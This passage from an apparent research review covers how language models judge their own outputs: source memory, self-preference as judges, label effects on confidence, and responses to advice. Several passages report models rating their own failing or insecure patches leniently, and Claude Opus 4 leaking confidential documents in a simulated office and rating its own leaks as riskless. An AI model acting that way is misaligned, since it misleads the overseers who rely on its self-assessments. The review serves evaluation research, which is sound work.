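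Llama 4, the largest model in total size, did about as well as the smaller ones, so Ranjan and colleagues suggest that the size of the sub-networks it uses for each token matters more than its total size. The evidence for this is thin, because they tested only one mixture-of-experts model and only one model of any kind did well. Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 also differ in their training, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of training from that of size.

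### Was the list still in the conversation?

A model can look up a pair only if the pair is still in its input. Ranjan and colleagues ran the models with Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computers, and kept its default limit on input length, which is much lower than the models can handle. If a conversation exceeded that limit, the model could have lost the start of the list, which could explain near-chance scores.

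Ollama's documentation gives a default context limit of 4,096 tokens. The release notes in NewReleases' *github rjmalagon/ollama-linux-amd-apu v0.6.7-rc1* list this default alongside support for Llama 4, so any version able to run all six models had a limit of at least 4,096. Newer versions set the limit according to the graphics card's memory. According to Ollama's *Context length*, it is still about 4,000 tokens on cards with less than 24 GiB and about 256,000 on cards with 48 GiB or more. NewReleases' notes list that change in a version from early 2026, after the Gemma 3 12B run dated November 2025. Ranjan and colleagues don't give dates for the other models' runs or the memory of their cards.

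When a conversation is too long, Ollama always keeps the system message and the latest message and cuts others, according to a comment in its source code. *Silent Truncation*, part of FAUN.dev's course on Ollama, adds that the program drops the oldest messages first and gives no warning at its normal logging level. In this experiment the oldest messages are the first word pairs. An experimenter would not notice their loss, because the model would still return a well-formed answer.

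Ranjan and colleagues do not report how long their conversations were, so the following figures are independent estimates based on the prompts in their supplement. They use assumed lengths of about 500 tokens for the system message, 60 for each word pair and its reply, and 40 for each test question and its reply. Feedback adds about 100 tokens to a message if the previous answer was right and up to about 160 if it was wrong.

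| List | Length at the last question, without feedback | Length at the last question, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pairs | about 1,500 tokens | about 3,400 to 4,500 tokens |
| 20 pairs | about 2,500 tokens | about 6,400 to 8,700 tokens |

Without feedback, conversations with either list length fit well within the limit. The length of the system message is the least certain number, because the supplement gives only a shortened version. But the full message would have to be about 2,100 tokens long before a 20-pair conversation exceeded the limit, and about 3,100 tokens long for a 10-pair one. A cut-off is therefore unlikely to explain the near-chance scores without feedback, since the models very probably had the whole list in context.

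Gemma 3 12B's inversion on 10-pair lists with feedback is less clear-cut. If the model copied and completed the pairs correctly and then got seven of the ten test questions wrong, its conversation would have reached about 3,800 tokens. Even if the conversation was somewhat longer, the model would have lost only the first pair or two, and only near the end of the test. Missing information should also make a model guess or always give the same answer, and neither would make it wrong seven times out of ten.

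The 20-pair lists with feedback are a problem because, under a limit of 4,096 tokens, Ollama would have started dropping pairs within the first few test questions. By the last question, it would have dropped at least 14 of the 20 pairs, and possibly all of them. Some of the results fit this. With feedback, Llama 4 became steadily more accurate during the test on short lists, but its accuracy fell sharply on long ones. Llama 3.3 also improved clearly on short lists but only weakly on long ones. However, longer lists may simply be harder, and any runs that used a newer version of Ollama on a graphics card with a lot of memory would have lost no pairs.

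Until someone settles this, it is safest not to treat the results for long lists with feedback as evidence about memory. An exact token count should settle it easily, and anyone can do one because Ranjan and colleagues have archived every run with its full system message.

### Did the models understand the question?

If the list was still there, the models may have misunderstood what they had to judge. The test instructions describe the test word as the first word of a pair "for which you reported the same word as word_2 or imagined it". The model has to work out that the question is about the second word, but the test message contains only the first, which the experimenters always supplied.

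A model that judged the test word itself would answer "external" every time and have a d' of zero. Gemma 3 27B QAT came close to this, and the other models also favored "external" on average. Feedback would partly correct the misunderstanding by showing the model that "internal" was sometimes the right answer. This would explain why the preference for "external" disappeared with feedback but the average ability to tell the sources apart did not improve.

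The experiment cannot show whether this happened, because the model gave only a source and a confidence rating. Asking for the second word as well would help distinguish a failure of source memory, in which the model recalls "rough" but says the experimenters provided it, from a misunderstanding of the question, in which it answers "sandpaper". It would also help to ask whether the second word had been a blank, since that requires the same lookup but doesn't mention imagining.

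### How much do 200 runs show?

The experimenters set the temperature to zero, so each model always picked its most probable token. Identical conversations would give nearly identical answers, so repeating them would add little evidence. The strength of the evidence from the 200 runs therefore depends on how much the conversations differed.

Gemma 3 12B gave much the same pattern of answers across its runs with feedback. The standard error of 0.02 implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 for d', compared with about 0.75 if the model had answered each of the ten questions independently with a 30% chance of being right. The small standard error therefore mostly shows that the pattern was repeatable with these particular materials.

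The order of the questions could partly explain Gemma 3 12B's negative average d'. PsychScanner's *Reality Monitoring Task with Feedback*, a tutorial, prints a list of 10 pairs with sources in this order: own, supplied, own, supplied, supplied, own, own, supplied, own, supplied. The test follows the same order. A judge that ignored the words and repeated the source named in the last feedback message would be wrong on seven of the nine questions that follow feedback, because the source usually changes from one question to the next. Its d' would be −0.88 or −1.35, depending on its first answer, and Gemma's average of −0.95 falls between the two. If the order were random, the same habit would be right about 45% of the time.

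Ranjan and colleagues report that they randomized the order of the questions, in which case the tutorial's list may be just one of many. But the recorded run from November 2025 starts with the same four pairs as that list, so it is worth checking whether the order was fixed. The archived runs would show this, and also whether the model's answers followed the feedback. Whether or not the order was fixed, the average d' alone doesn't establish that Gemma 3 12B knew where the words came from and gave the opposite answer.

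The study has other limits, most of which Ranjan and colleagues point out. All six models come from two families, and when the paper appeared in July 2026, all were more than a year old and none was a frontier model. The experimenters tried only one wording of the feedback and one temperature. They did not look inside the models, so their results do not explain why feedback reversed the answers. The task is also narrow, since it asks about single related words, while a model at work might need to keep track of documents, tool output and its own earlier claims.

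### People and newer models

The models' errors in the delayed format look a little like the externalization bias in people. Without feedback, the models attributed about 62% of their own items to the experimenters and only about 24% of supplied items to themselves. But according to Ranjan and colleagues, people who do similar word-pair tasks can still tell the sources apart well above chance, while most of these models could not. For five of the six models, there is good evidence of a tendency to attribute items to the experimenters, but not of source memory.

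Ranjan and colleagues call their comparison with people qualitative because the human studies differ in design and number of trials. They also report that, on the same materials, people were as confident in wrong source judgments about imagined words as in right ones. The models' confidence was similarly uninformative about accuracy in the delayed format, although people in such studies cannot look back at the list.

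People are more likely to think they saw a word if it came to mind easily, so closely related pairs cause more false memories. In Experiment 1, however, the models miscopied related pairs slightly less often than unrelated ones. A 50-point increase in the relatedness rating lowered the odds of a copying error by about a quarter. This would be expected of a system that predicts the next word, because a related word is already probable before the model copies it.

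One small test used a more capable model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. In May 2026, PsychScanner's developers gave it the task with feedback in the tutorial with the 10-pair list. It got all ten source judgments right and rated its confidence 6 every time. Guessing would produce ten correct answers about once in a thousand attempts, so the model could clearly tell the sources apart on this list. The service that ran it allowed inputs of up to 131,072 tokens, so the input was not cut off. The model can also reason in writing before it answers.

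This was a software demonstration with a single run and revised feedback, so it is not a replication. The model made no mistakes and never received a correction, so the run doesn't show how it would respond to one. Its constant confidence also leaves Type 2 AUC undefined. The run does show that a model can solve the task with feedback, and that the older models' near-chance scores don't necessarily apply to newer ones.

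In the other tutorial, PsychScanner's developers gave four pairs in the single-turn format to SmolLM2, a very small model with 360 million parameters, and it did much worse. It answered "external" for all four, including the two in which it had filled a blank, so the perfect score on own items in Experiment 1 does not extend to every model. But SmolLM2 had filled both blanks by repeating the first word of the pair, writing "sandpaper" after "sandpaper". The experimenters had supplied that word, so "external" was true of the word itself, though the scoring would mark it wrong.

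## The same text judged as the model's own and as someone else's

In the word-pair experiment, the models had to identify where a word came from. People who use a model to check answers or code care instead about whether its judgment of a text depends on who wrote it. Researchers call it *self-preference* when a model rates its own work above other models' work. An *ownership effect* is the narrower case in which a model judges the same text differently depending on whether it sees the text as its own or as someone else's.

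### Comparing a model's answers with other models' answers

Early experiments gave a model two answers to the same question, one of its own and one from another model, and asked which was better. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models tended to pick their own. It also found that models could recognize their own text, and that those better at recognizing it tended to prefer it more strongly.

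A model may be right to prefer its own answers, since a strong model's answers are often better. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, therefore used tasks with checkable answers and looked at cases in which the judge's own answer was worse. The judges still tended to favor their own answers.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, extended this approach to judges that check one requirement at a time. They counted how often a judge marks a requirement as met when the answer fails it, and compared the judge's own answers with those from other model families:

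self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of other families' failures that it passes)

A judge that wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5, while one that wrongly passes both at the same rate has a ratio of 1.

Pombal and colleagues had twelve models judge answers from all twelve against requirements from two sets of tasks that a program can check. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as avoiding commas, and the part of LiveCodeBench they used has 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests. The researchers did not tell the judges who had written each answer, so a judge could favor its own only because of something in the text.

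On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but most only slightly, and Pombal and colleagues count two of them as statistically reliable. Some ratios on LiveCodeBench were far larger: 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for gpt-oss-120b and 20.15 for GPT-5. A small denominator probably explains much of GPT-5's ratio. Its verdicts on LiveCodeBench were right 97% of the time, so it can't have passed much faulty code by other models, and a ratio of 20 could come from rates of 20% and 1%.

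Not every judge favored itself. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with requirements that call for judgment, so Pombal and colleagues had to use a majority vote of five models as the ground truth. By that standard, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100. But both Llama 4 models had ratios below 1, so they were harder on their own failures than on those of other model families.

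### Why these comparisons are hard to interpret

A model's own answers differ in quality from other models' answers. A strong programmer's remaining mistakes are subtle, so a judge may miss them whether or not it wrote the code. GPT-5's programs passed 94% of the tests, and the remaining failures tended to be hard for all the judges to detect.

Pombal and colleagues tried to remove this difference by grouping programs by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was 13.7 in the hardest of the four groups they compared, 14.7 and 7.4 in the middle two, and 0 in the easiest. When they included only tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed, the ratios were between 5.5 and 12.3. Difficulty therefore doesn't seem to account for all of GPT-5's self-preference. It may account for much more of gpt-oss-120b's, whose ratio fell from 5.97 to 1.13 in the hardest group.

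These controls don't rule out another explanation. A model that misreads a programming problem will probably misread it again when it acts as the judge. It will then accept a program that correctly solves the problem as it misread it. Another model's program may fail for a different reason, which the judge can detect. This could produce a high ratio even if the judge could not identify its own programs.

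A model's own text also differs from other text in style. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) report that judges give higher scores to text with low *perplexity*, meaning text they find easy to predict, and a model's own text is bound to be predictable to it. Pombal and colleagues checked this by comparing texts of similar perplexity. Among the most predictable quarter, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, but only 1.03 on HealthBench. They could conclude little about the less predictable texts, because few were the judge's own.

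Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each text, then grouped the judges' own programs by the answer. The ratio was 1.88 for programs the judge recognized as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. Judges may be lenient because they recognize their work, or they may tend to claim any program that looks right to them, so that the same good impression leads them both to claim a program and to pass it. Distinguishing these explanations requires changing the apparent author while keeping the text the same.

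### Moving a wrong claim out of the model's own reasoning

Chen and colleagues tried to do this with their planted claims, which were wrong steps in arithmetic problems or logic puzzles, such as 5 × 16 = 96. They kept the tasks in which the model carried on for two turns without correcting the claim, then told the model to audit its reasoning, explicitly identify any wrong intermediate result and correct it.

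In the baseline condition, the model got only this instruction. In the others, a second copy of the claim came just before the instruction, under the label of a user, a calculator or memory. Another language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, read each reply and decided whether it explicitly identified the claim as wrong. Here is how often it did so in three of the twelve combinations of model and task, with 30 tasks in each:

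| Model and task | Own reasoning only | Copy from user | Copy from calculator | Copy in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, generated logic puzzles | 0% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, arithmetic | 76.7% | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

At least one relabeling made a statistically significant difference in 10 of the 12 combinations, or in 9 after correcting for the large number of comparisons. In those 10, the most effective relabeling raised the rate by 23 to 93 percentage points.

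With 30 tasks, each task is worth 3.3 percentage points, and the rates are not very stable. When Chen and colleagues reran Qwen2.5-72B on the arithmetic tasks, the baseline rose from 16.7% to 30% and the memory condition from 70% to 80%. The gap between them was about 50 points in both runs.

The changes for gpt-oss-20b were not significant. It is a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, and it already flagged most of the errors without any relabeling. In a smaller check with 57 trials, DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, flagged every error in every condition. But Qwen3-30B, also with reasoning switched on, flagged 53% of the errors in the baseline condition and 83% when the copy was in memory, so reasoning doesn't guarantee a high rate in every condition.

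### The label and the second copy

The problem with this comparison is that the baseline contains the wrong claim only once, somewhere in the reasoning, while every other condition repeats it right before the instruction to look for errors. The repetition itself could draw the model's attention to the claim.

Chen and colleagues addressed this on the Qwen2.5-72B arithmetic tasks with what they call a wrapper ladder. Each step marks off the claim more strongly than the last, and only the top step gives it a role:

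| How the second copy appeared | Replies that flagged the claim |
|---|---|
| No second copy | 16.7% |
| In square brackets | 33.3% |
| After the word "NOTE" | 36.7% |
| Between tags with no meaning | 40.0% |
| In a memory block in the system message | 70.0% |

A copy with no stated source therefore produced up to 23 of the 53 points. The memory block added the other 30.

A stricter control placed the second copy at the end of the model's own reasoning. The model flagged the claim in 23.3% of replies, compared with 70.0% in the memory condition. Both conditions had the same number of copies, in the same positions and with the same wording, so this is the best evidence that presenting the claim as external makes a difference. The evidence comes from a single model on 30 arithmetic tasks.

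Most of the 30 points seem to come from a word that describes the claim as something stored or looked up, rather than from the role label, as Chen and colleagues suggest. The last step of the ladder changes the role to "system" but also introduces the word "memory". When they kept the system role and changed only the word in the tag, the model flagged 63.3% of the claims under "retrieved", 50.0% under "note" and 30.0% under the nonsense word "xqzy". A system message with the nonsense tag did no better than plain brackets.

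### Saying that a claim is wrong and getting the answer right

In the baseline condition on arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B gave the right final answer 77% of the time despite the planted error, and Llama 3.3 did so 70% of the time. Relabeling changed these figures by −13 to +17 points, but no change was significant. With the calculator label, Llama 3.3 flagged 3% of the errors but got 87% of the answers right. With the memory label, it flagged 87% of the errors and got 57% of the answers right.

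The label had its clearest effect on whether the model commented on the error. Chen and colleagues explain this by what they call addressability, the ability to treat a claim as a separate object that one can name and reject. In their view, a message from someone else invites a reply, such as "the memory says 96, but that is incorrect", in a way that a line in the middle of one's own working does not. General warnings didn't help Qwen2.5-72B, which flagged only 3.3% of the claims when the experimenters told it that its previous thoughts might contain errors.

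A clearer request might help more. One version of the audit instruction told the model to point out wrong values "by name". This raised the baseline from 16.7% to 33.3%, but the memory condition reached only 40.0%, which shrank the gap to 7 points. Three other rewordings left gaps of 27 to 40 points. Chen and colleagues reasonably don't conclude much from one wording, but the result would be expected if part of the effect depends on how a model understands the request.

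A more serious gap is that they planted only false claims, so a model that rejected everything in a memory block would get a perfect score.

A second experiment is harder to explain as conversational habit because it measured final answers. Chen and colleagues took problems that the model had solved correctly and inserted a wrong claim. Qwen2.5-72B adopted the claim as its final answer about 83% of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when the same claim came from a user, a tool or memory. The 83% figure is surprising because the model often recovered in the first experiment. The difference may be due to the instructions, since those in the first experiment were to look for wrong results and correct them.

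A simple instruction removed much of the model's resistance to outside claims. When the experimenters told the model to treat the memory as true and not to verify it, the adoption rate rose from 3.3% to 70%.

### Confidence in identical answers

Labels also affect how sure a model is. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open-weight models four-option questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They put each option either in the assistant's slot, as the model's own answer, or in the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct.

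They measured confidence in three ways. One was the probability the model gave to the word "true" when asked whether the answer was correct. The other two were a percentage the model stated and its choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers.

| Measure of confidence | Extra confidence in own answer | Calibration error, own answer | Calibration error, user's answer |
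|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Phrases | 26.8 points | 0.501 | 0.240 |

The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bands, with each band weighted by the number of judgments in it.

The "up to 26%" in the paper's summary is the average over six models for the phrases in the bottom row. On that measure, the extra confidence ranged from 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 46 for Qwen3 30B. It also appeared on other tasks, with average gaps of about 7 to 20 points on school mathematics, questions about common misconceptions and a version of MMLU without answer options. For GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the experiment, the gaps on MMLU were 8 to 22 points.

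Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting a model's answer as part of the user's message before asking the model how sure it is. In their data this clearly reduces overconfidence, but it may not make the model's confidence more useful.

Only one of the four options to each question is right, so confidence should average 25% per option, or 100% in total. The models' totals were much higher, between 198% and 315% for answers labelled as their own and between 135% and 243% for answers labelled as a user's. Anything that lowers confidence on every option will therefore improve calibration here, whether or not the model gets better at telling right options from wrong ones.

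The Brier score, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also report, allows a rough check. It is the average squared difference between confidence and the truth, which counts as 1 for a right option and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A judge that knew nothing and always answered 25% would score

0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ 0.188.

When judging their own answers, the models averaged 0.297, 0.547 and 0.433 on the three measures, all worse than a constant 25% would score. When the answers were relabeled as a user's, the averages were 0.208, 0.352 and 0.181. Only the phrases, at 0.181, scored slightly better than the constant 25%.

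A plot of the individual answers shows some sign of a real improvement under the user label. Some wrong options got almost no confidence under the user label but up to 60% under the assistant label. In those cases the model could apparently identify the option as wrong, but the assistant label overrode this. However, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues generally saw no clear difference in how confidence behaved on right and wrong options. They do not report an AUC, which would settle whether the improvement is real.

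The answers were identical, but the prompts differed slightly. The experimenters asked about "your answer" with the assistant label and "the answer" with the user label. The user's message introduced the item as a multiple-choice question "with answer", so no user claimed to believe the answer. The experimenters also went through all four options for each question, so the model would not have chosen at least three of the four answers presented as its own.

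When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues read confidence directly from the probabilities of the answer letters, the training that turns a base model into an assistant added 13 points to the calibration error, and the chat format added fewer than 3. They do not claim that labels are the main cause of overconfidence.

### Rating code that the model has just written

When an experimenter puts an option in the assistant's slot, it is labeled as the model's own even though the model didn't write it. An *on-policy item* is one that the tested model has just generated. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) varied both the label and the true author in tests with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

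In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software problems that a weaker model had failed to solve. A patch counted as correct if it passed the project's tests. Each model then rated the correctness of its patch in a new conversation that showed the patch in a user's message, in the turn after writing it, or in the same reply as the patch.

Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones with an AUC, here the chance that a passing patch gets a higher rating than a failing one. The AUC was 0.99 when GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated them in the next turn, and 0.89 when it rated them in the same reply. Ratings of passing patches rose only a little, while ratings of failing patches rose more, so GPT-5 became worse at telling the two apart as well as more lenient.

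The drop appeared only in self-evaluation. The AUC stayed at 0.99 when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, even though the prompt presented them as Claude's own earlier work.

This design addresses shared misunderstandings. If GPT-5 had missed its bugs because it misread the problem a second time, it should have missed them in a new conversation too. Instead, it spotted them there, but rated the buggy patches more leniently just after writing them. However, an AUC of 0.99 is very high for a judge that only reads the code, so the failing patches were probably easy to recognize. With subtler bugs, GPT-5 could both misread the problem again and be more lenient toward patches it had just written.

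In another experiment, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code, supposedly from its maintainers, that asked for insecure practices such as unsafe database queries. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied and asked the same model whether to approve them. In one setting, the model was five times more likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation implied that the model had written it. Every patch was insecure, so the result shows greater leniency towards bad patches but not whether implied authorship also affects how the model judges good ones.

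In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked confidential documents by email. It rated the risk of some of these leaks 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when they appeared as its own action. Large differences in the other direction also occurred, but were five to ten times less common. Khullar and colleagues found that giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't reliably help.

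Telling a model outright who had written the code made little difference. In a new conversation, average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of 10 whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The bias appeared when the conversation itself implied that the model had written the code, and it was strongest when the model really had.

The bias often vanished or reversed when the text was by other authors. Khullar and colleagues had the models rate the harmfulness of fixed essays, with and without a suggestion that the model had written them. Three of the ten models were more lenient when the essays were attributed to them, and seven were harsher. Average shifts ranged from +0.74 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to −2.42 for Gemma 3 27B. A test that used only such essays would miss the leniency that the same models show towards their own code.

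This seems to conflict with the work on confidence, where putting an arbitrary option in the assistant's slot was enough. The length of the text may explain the difference. A single letter or a short sum has no style to mark it as someone else's, while an essay or a patch contains many signs of who wrote it. If this is right, the label should matter most for short texts, and real authorship should matter more as texts get longer. None of the experiments varied length to test this.

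### Accepting a correction to one's own draft

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, looked for a related effect in which a model resists valid corrections to its own writing, but did not find it.

Four mid-sized models wrote drafts for IFEval prompts, and the official checking program picked out drafts that broke an instruction. For each one, the experimenters found a small edit that, according to the program, fixed the fault without breaking anything else. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in its original conversation, and a model from a different family did the same in a new conversation. Neither model was told that a program had approved the edit.

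Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to 2.7), so models were, if anything, slightly more willing to accept corrections to their own drafts. Guey and Bougault estimate that their test could have missed effects smaller than about 13 points.

The weak point is the choice of comparison. Models judging their own drafts had similar rejection rates, from 13.7% to 17.5%, while the other models' rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6% depending on whose drafts they saw. Comparison with a strict model could therefore hide an author's reluctance, while comparison with a lenient one could make an author seem reluctant when it isn't. An early pilot avoided this problem by showing the same model the same draft, labeled either as "a draft you wrote" or as another model's.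 Acceptance was 44.3% and 43.5%, respectively. But the pilot had only 11 drafts and relied on stated authorship, which also had little effect on code ratings in the work of Khullar and colleagues.

When authors rejected a good edit, they cited a fault in the edit in 38 of 39 cases, for example that it spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. In the other case, the author said it preferred the original. Stated reasons may differ from what produced the decision, so this is weak evidence that pride of authorship plays no part.

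The result is compatible with a bias in self-evaluation because the tasks differ. A model that rates its own patch has to find the faults itself, whereas the models in this experiment judged a supplied edit that already pointed to the fault in the draft. IFEval also seems to be a poor place to look for self-preference, since most of the ratios Pombal and colleagues found there were close to 1.

### Do models trust users more than themselves?

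Other research appears to point in the opposite direction. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, studied how models weigh their own statements against a user's in a conversation. A model can be stubborn if it gives its own statements too much weight, or overly agreeable if it gives the user's too much. According to Chen and colleagues, who cite a 2026 version of the work, the main result is that most instruction-tuned models trust the user's statements about something over the assistant's. Yet in Chen and colleagues' own experiment, models rejected a false claim more readily when it came from a user than when it appeared in the models' own reasoning.

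Three different measures favor the model's own text. Models flagged a user's claims more often than their own, Qwen2.5-72B adopted wrong claims from its own reasoning far more often than from a user, and the models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested gave a user's answers less confidence than their own. A model could object to a user's claim more often and still end up relying on it, which would reconcile the flagging rates with the finding of Pan and colleagues. But this difference in measures doesn't explain the adoption and confidence results.

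A simple difference in training probably doesn't explain the disagreement either, because the preference for users and the ownership effect on confidence both appear in instruction-tuned models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the two labels only in tuned models, because base models have no chat roles, so their results can't show whether tuning creates the effect. Training recipes differ between models, so some of the disagreement could come from which models each group chose.

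The most plausible explanation is the difference between the tasks. In the test by Pan and colleagues, as Chen and colleagues describe it, the user and the assistant make statements about the same thing. When the statements conflict and the model can't check them, siding with the user is often sensible, since people usually know more about their own plans and circumstances than a model does. The ownership experiments use a single claim, which the model can check against arithmetic or general knowledge. The model may then check a claim from someone else when it would not check its own earlier step. This fits the finding that Qwen2.5-72B accepted most of the false claims when it was told not to verify its memory.

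A direct test would give the same models some claims they can check and some they cannot, with and without a competing statement from the assistant. If the type of task explains the results, a model should side with the user on a claim it cannot check, such as the date of the user's appointment, but still catch more errors in the user's sums than in its own.

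## How advice, challenge and correctness labels move a model's judgments

When a user disputes a model's answer, or another model proposes a different one, the first model's confidence in its answer should change by an amount that depends on how confident it was and how reliable the other party is. If both are known, experimenters can calculate that amount using probability theory and measure how far the actual change differs from it.

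### The ideal response

The calculation is simplest in odds, which are the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. A model that is 80% confident has odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4. An adviser who is right 70% of the time has odds of 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33. In a choice between two options, the model should multiply its odds by the adviser's if they agree, and divide if they disagree:

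agreement: 4 × 2.33 ≈ 9.3, so confidence rises to 9.3/10.3 ≈ 90%

disagreement: 4 / 2.33 ≈ 1.7, so confidence falls to 1.7/2.7 ≈ 63%

The model should keep its answer in both cases. It should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its confidence in its own answer. An adviser who is right half the time has odds of 1, so the advice should change nothing.

In this example, confidence falls by 17 points after disagreement but rises by only 10 after agreement, although the two pieces of advice are equally strong. A larger fall than rise is therefore not in itself a bias.

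The rule assumes that the model's confidence is accurate and that the adviser's errors are independent of the model's. Two models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. For the same reason, a model should not become more confident after seeing its own earlier answer, because that answer came from the knowledge it is already using.

### A visible answer and an invented adviser

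Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, compared models with this ideal. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 12B, the model whose source judgments fell below chance under feedback in the word-pair experiment. They asked it which of two numbers was the latitude of a city, for example 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second prompt then told it what another language model had answered and how often that model was right, from 50% to 100%. The experimenters invented this adviser and chose its answer and accuracy. In one condition, they replaced its answer with "xx", so the model got no advice.

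They also varied whether the model could see its own first answer, either leaving it in the assistant's slot or replacing it with "xx". Nobody can run this test on people, because they would remember their first answer.

The experimenters measured confidence from the model's probabilities for the two answer letters, not from a rating that the model stated (Kumaran studied stated confidence in 2026). They rescaled these probabilities to match the model's accuracy as closely as possible on other latitude questions. They then tracked confidence in the first answer, even if the model later switched. The table gives the results for 2,000 questions. The last two columns show how many percentage points the final confidence was above or below the ideal.

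| Advice | Changed answers, first answer hidden | Changed answers, first answer visible | Confidence against ideal, hidden | Confidence against ideal, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agrees | near 0% | 0% | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% | −30.0 | +8.6 |

The 12% is calculated from the averages that Kumaran and colleagues report. It is the baseline, because the model had no new information and changed its answer only because of random sampling and small differences in the prompt.

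The first bias is the 21 points of extra confidence when the model saw its own answer and got no advice. The second is the 30-point shortfall when the adviser disagreed and the first answer was hidden. In that condition, the model's confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as it should have. After agreement it moved 1.1 times as far, so the model overreacted to contradiction but hardly at all to support. (These ratios cannot cover an adviser who is right half the time, because the ideal change is then zero.)

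When the first answer was visible and the adviser disagreed, confidence ended up only 8.6 points from the ideal, mostly because an unwarranted boost from seeing the answer offset an excessive drop from the disagreement. After subtracting that boost, Kumaran and colleagues found that the disagreement lowered confidence about twice as much as it should have.

The confidence levels at which the model switched show how strong the second bias is. An ideal judge would never switch because of an adviser who is right half the time, but Gemma 3 12B, with its first answer hidden, usually did so when its confidence was below 77%. For advisers who are right 60% and 70% of the time, the ideal thresholds are 60% and 70%, but the model's were 92% and 96%. With 80% confidence and an adviser who is right 70% of the time, as in the worked example, it would usually have given up an answer it should have kept.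 Errors in the confidence scale are too small to explain this, since confidence differed from accuracy by 9 points on average on other latitude questions.

### Whose answer is it?

Several simpler explanations for the first bias are possible, and Kumaran and colleagues tested three of them.

One experiment tested whether the model copies the visible answer without looking at the question again. The assistant's slot held either the right or the wrong answer to a trivial question, which of two numbers is even. The model changed the answer 74.5% of the time when it was wrong and 8.8% of the time when it was right. So it did not copy blindly, but it kept about a quarter of the wrong answers on a question that it could always answer correctly.

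Another possible explanation is that the model gives more weight to text in the conversation than to knowledge from training. To test this, they listed 400 invented cities with their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts were in the conversation too. The bias was about as large as before.

In the third test, the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size, and the bias disappeared. The model changed 33.2% of the answers when they were visible and 31.3% when they were hidden. This is the reverse of what the odds rule requires, because another model's answer is at least some evidence and the model's own earlier answer is none, but seeing an answer made the model less likely to change it only when the answer was its own.

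A weakness of the control is that its prompt described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which could have led the model to discount the other model's answer. The main experiment attached no such warning to the model's own answer. The result also differs from what Khullar and colleagues found for code, where naming the author made little difference, but the two findings are compatible if labels matter most for short texts.

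Both biases appeared in other models, with one important difference:

| Model | Changed after disagreement, own answer hidden | Changed after disagreement, own answer visible | Drop in confidence relative to the ideal, own answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 times |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 times |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measurable |

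Showing GPT-4o its own answer barely reduced how often it changed that answer when advice contradicted it. Without advice, it behaved like the other models, changing 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden and 0.7% when they were visible. The 35.2% is odd because the model had received no new information. A prompt that hides the first answer and offers a chance to change it seems to be enough to make GPT-4o change some answers, so part of its apparent reaction to advice may be a reaction to the prompt.

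OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, showed the same resistance as the two Gemma models in a smaller test with 150 questions per condition. OpenAI does not expose the probabilities needed to measure o1-preview's confidence. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all, so the pattern does not hold for every model.

All these questions have short answers and come with advice from an adviser whose accuracy is stated, but Kumaran and colleagues extended the work from latitudes to other subjects. They fitted a statistical model containing both biases to Gemma 3 12B's answers on four-option factual questions, and the fitted model then predicted Gemma's confidence on school mathematics problems well.

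### A user's rebuttal and a side-by-side comparison

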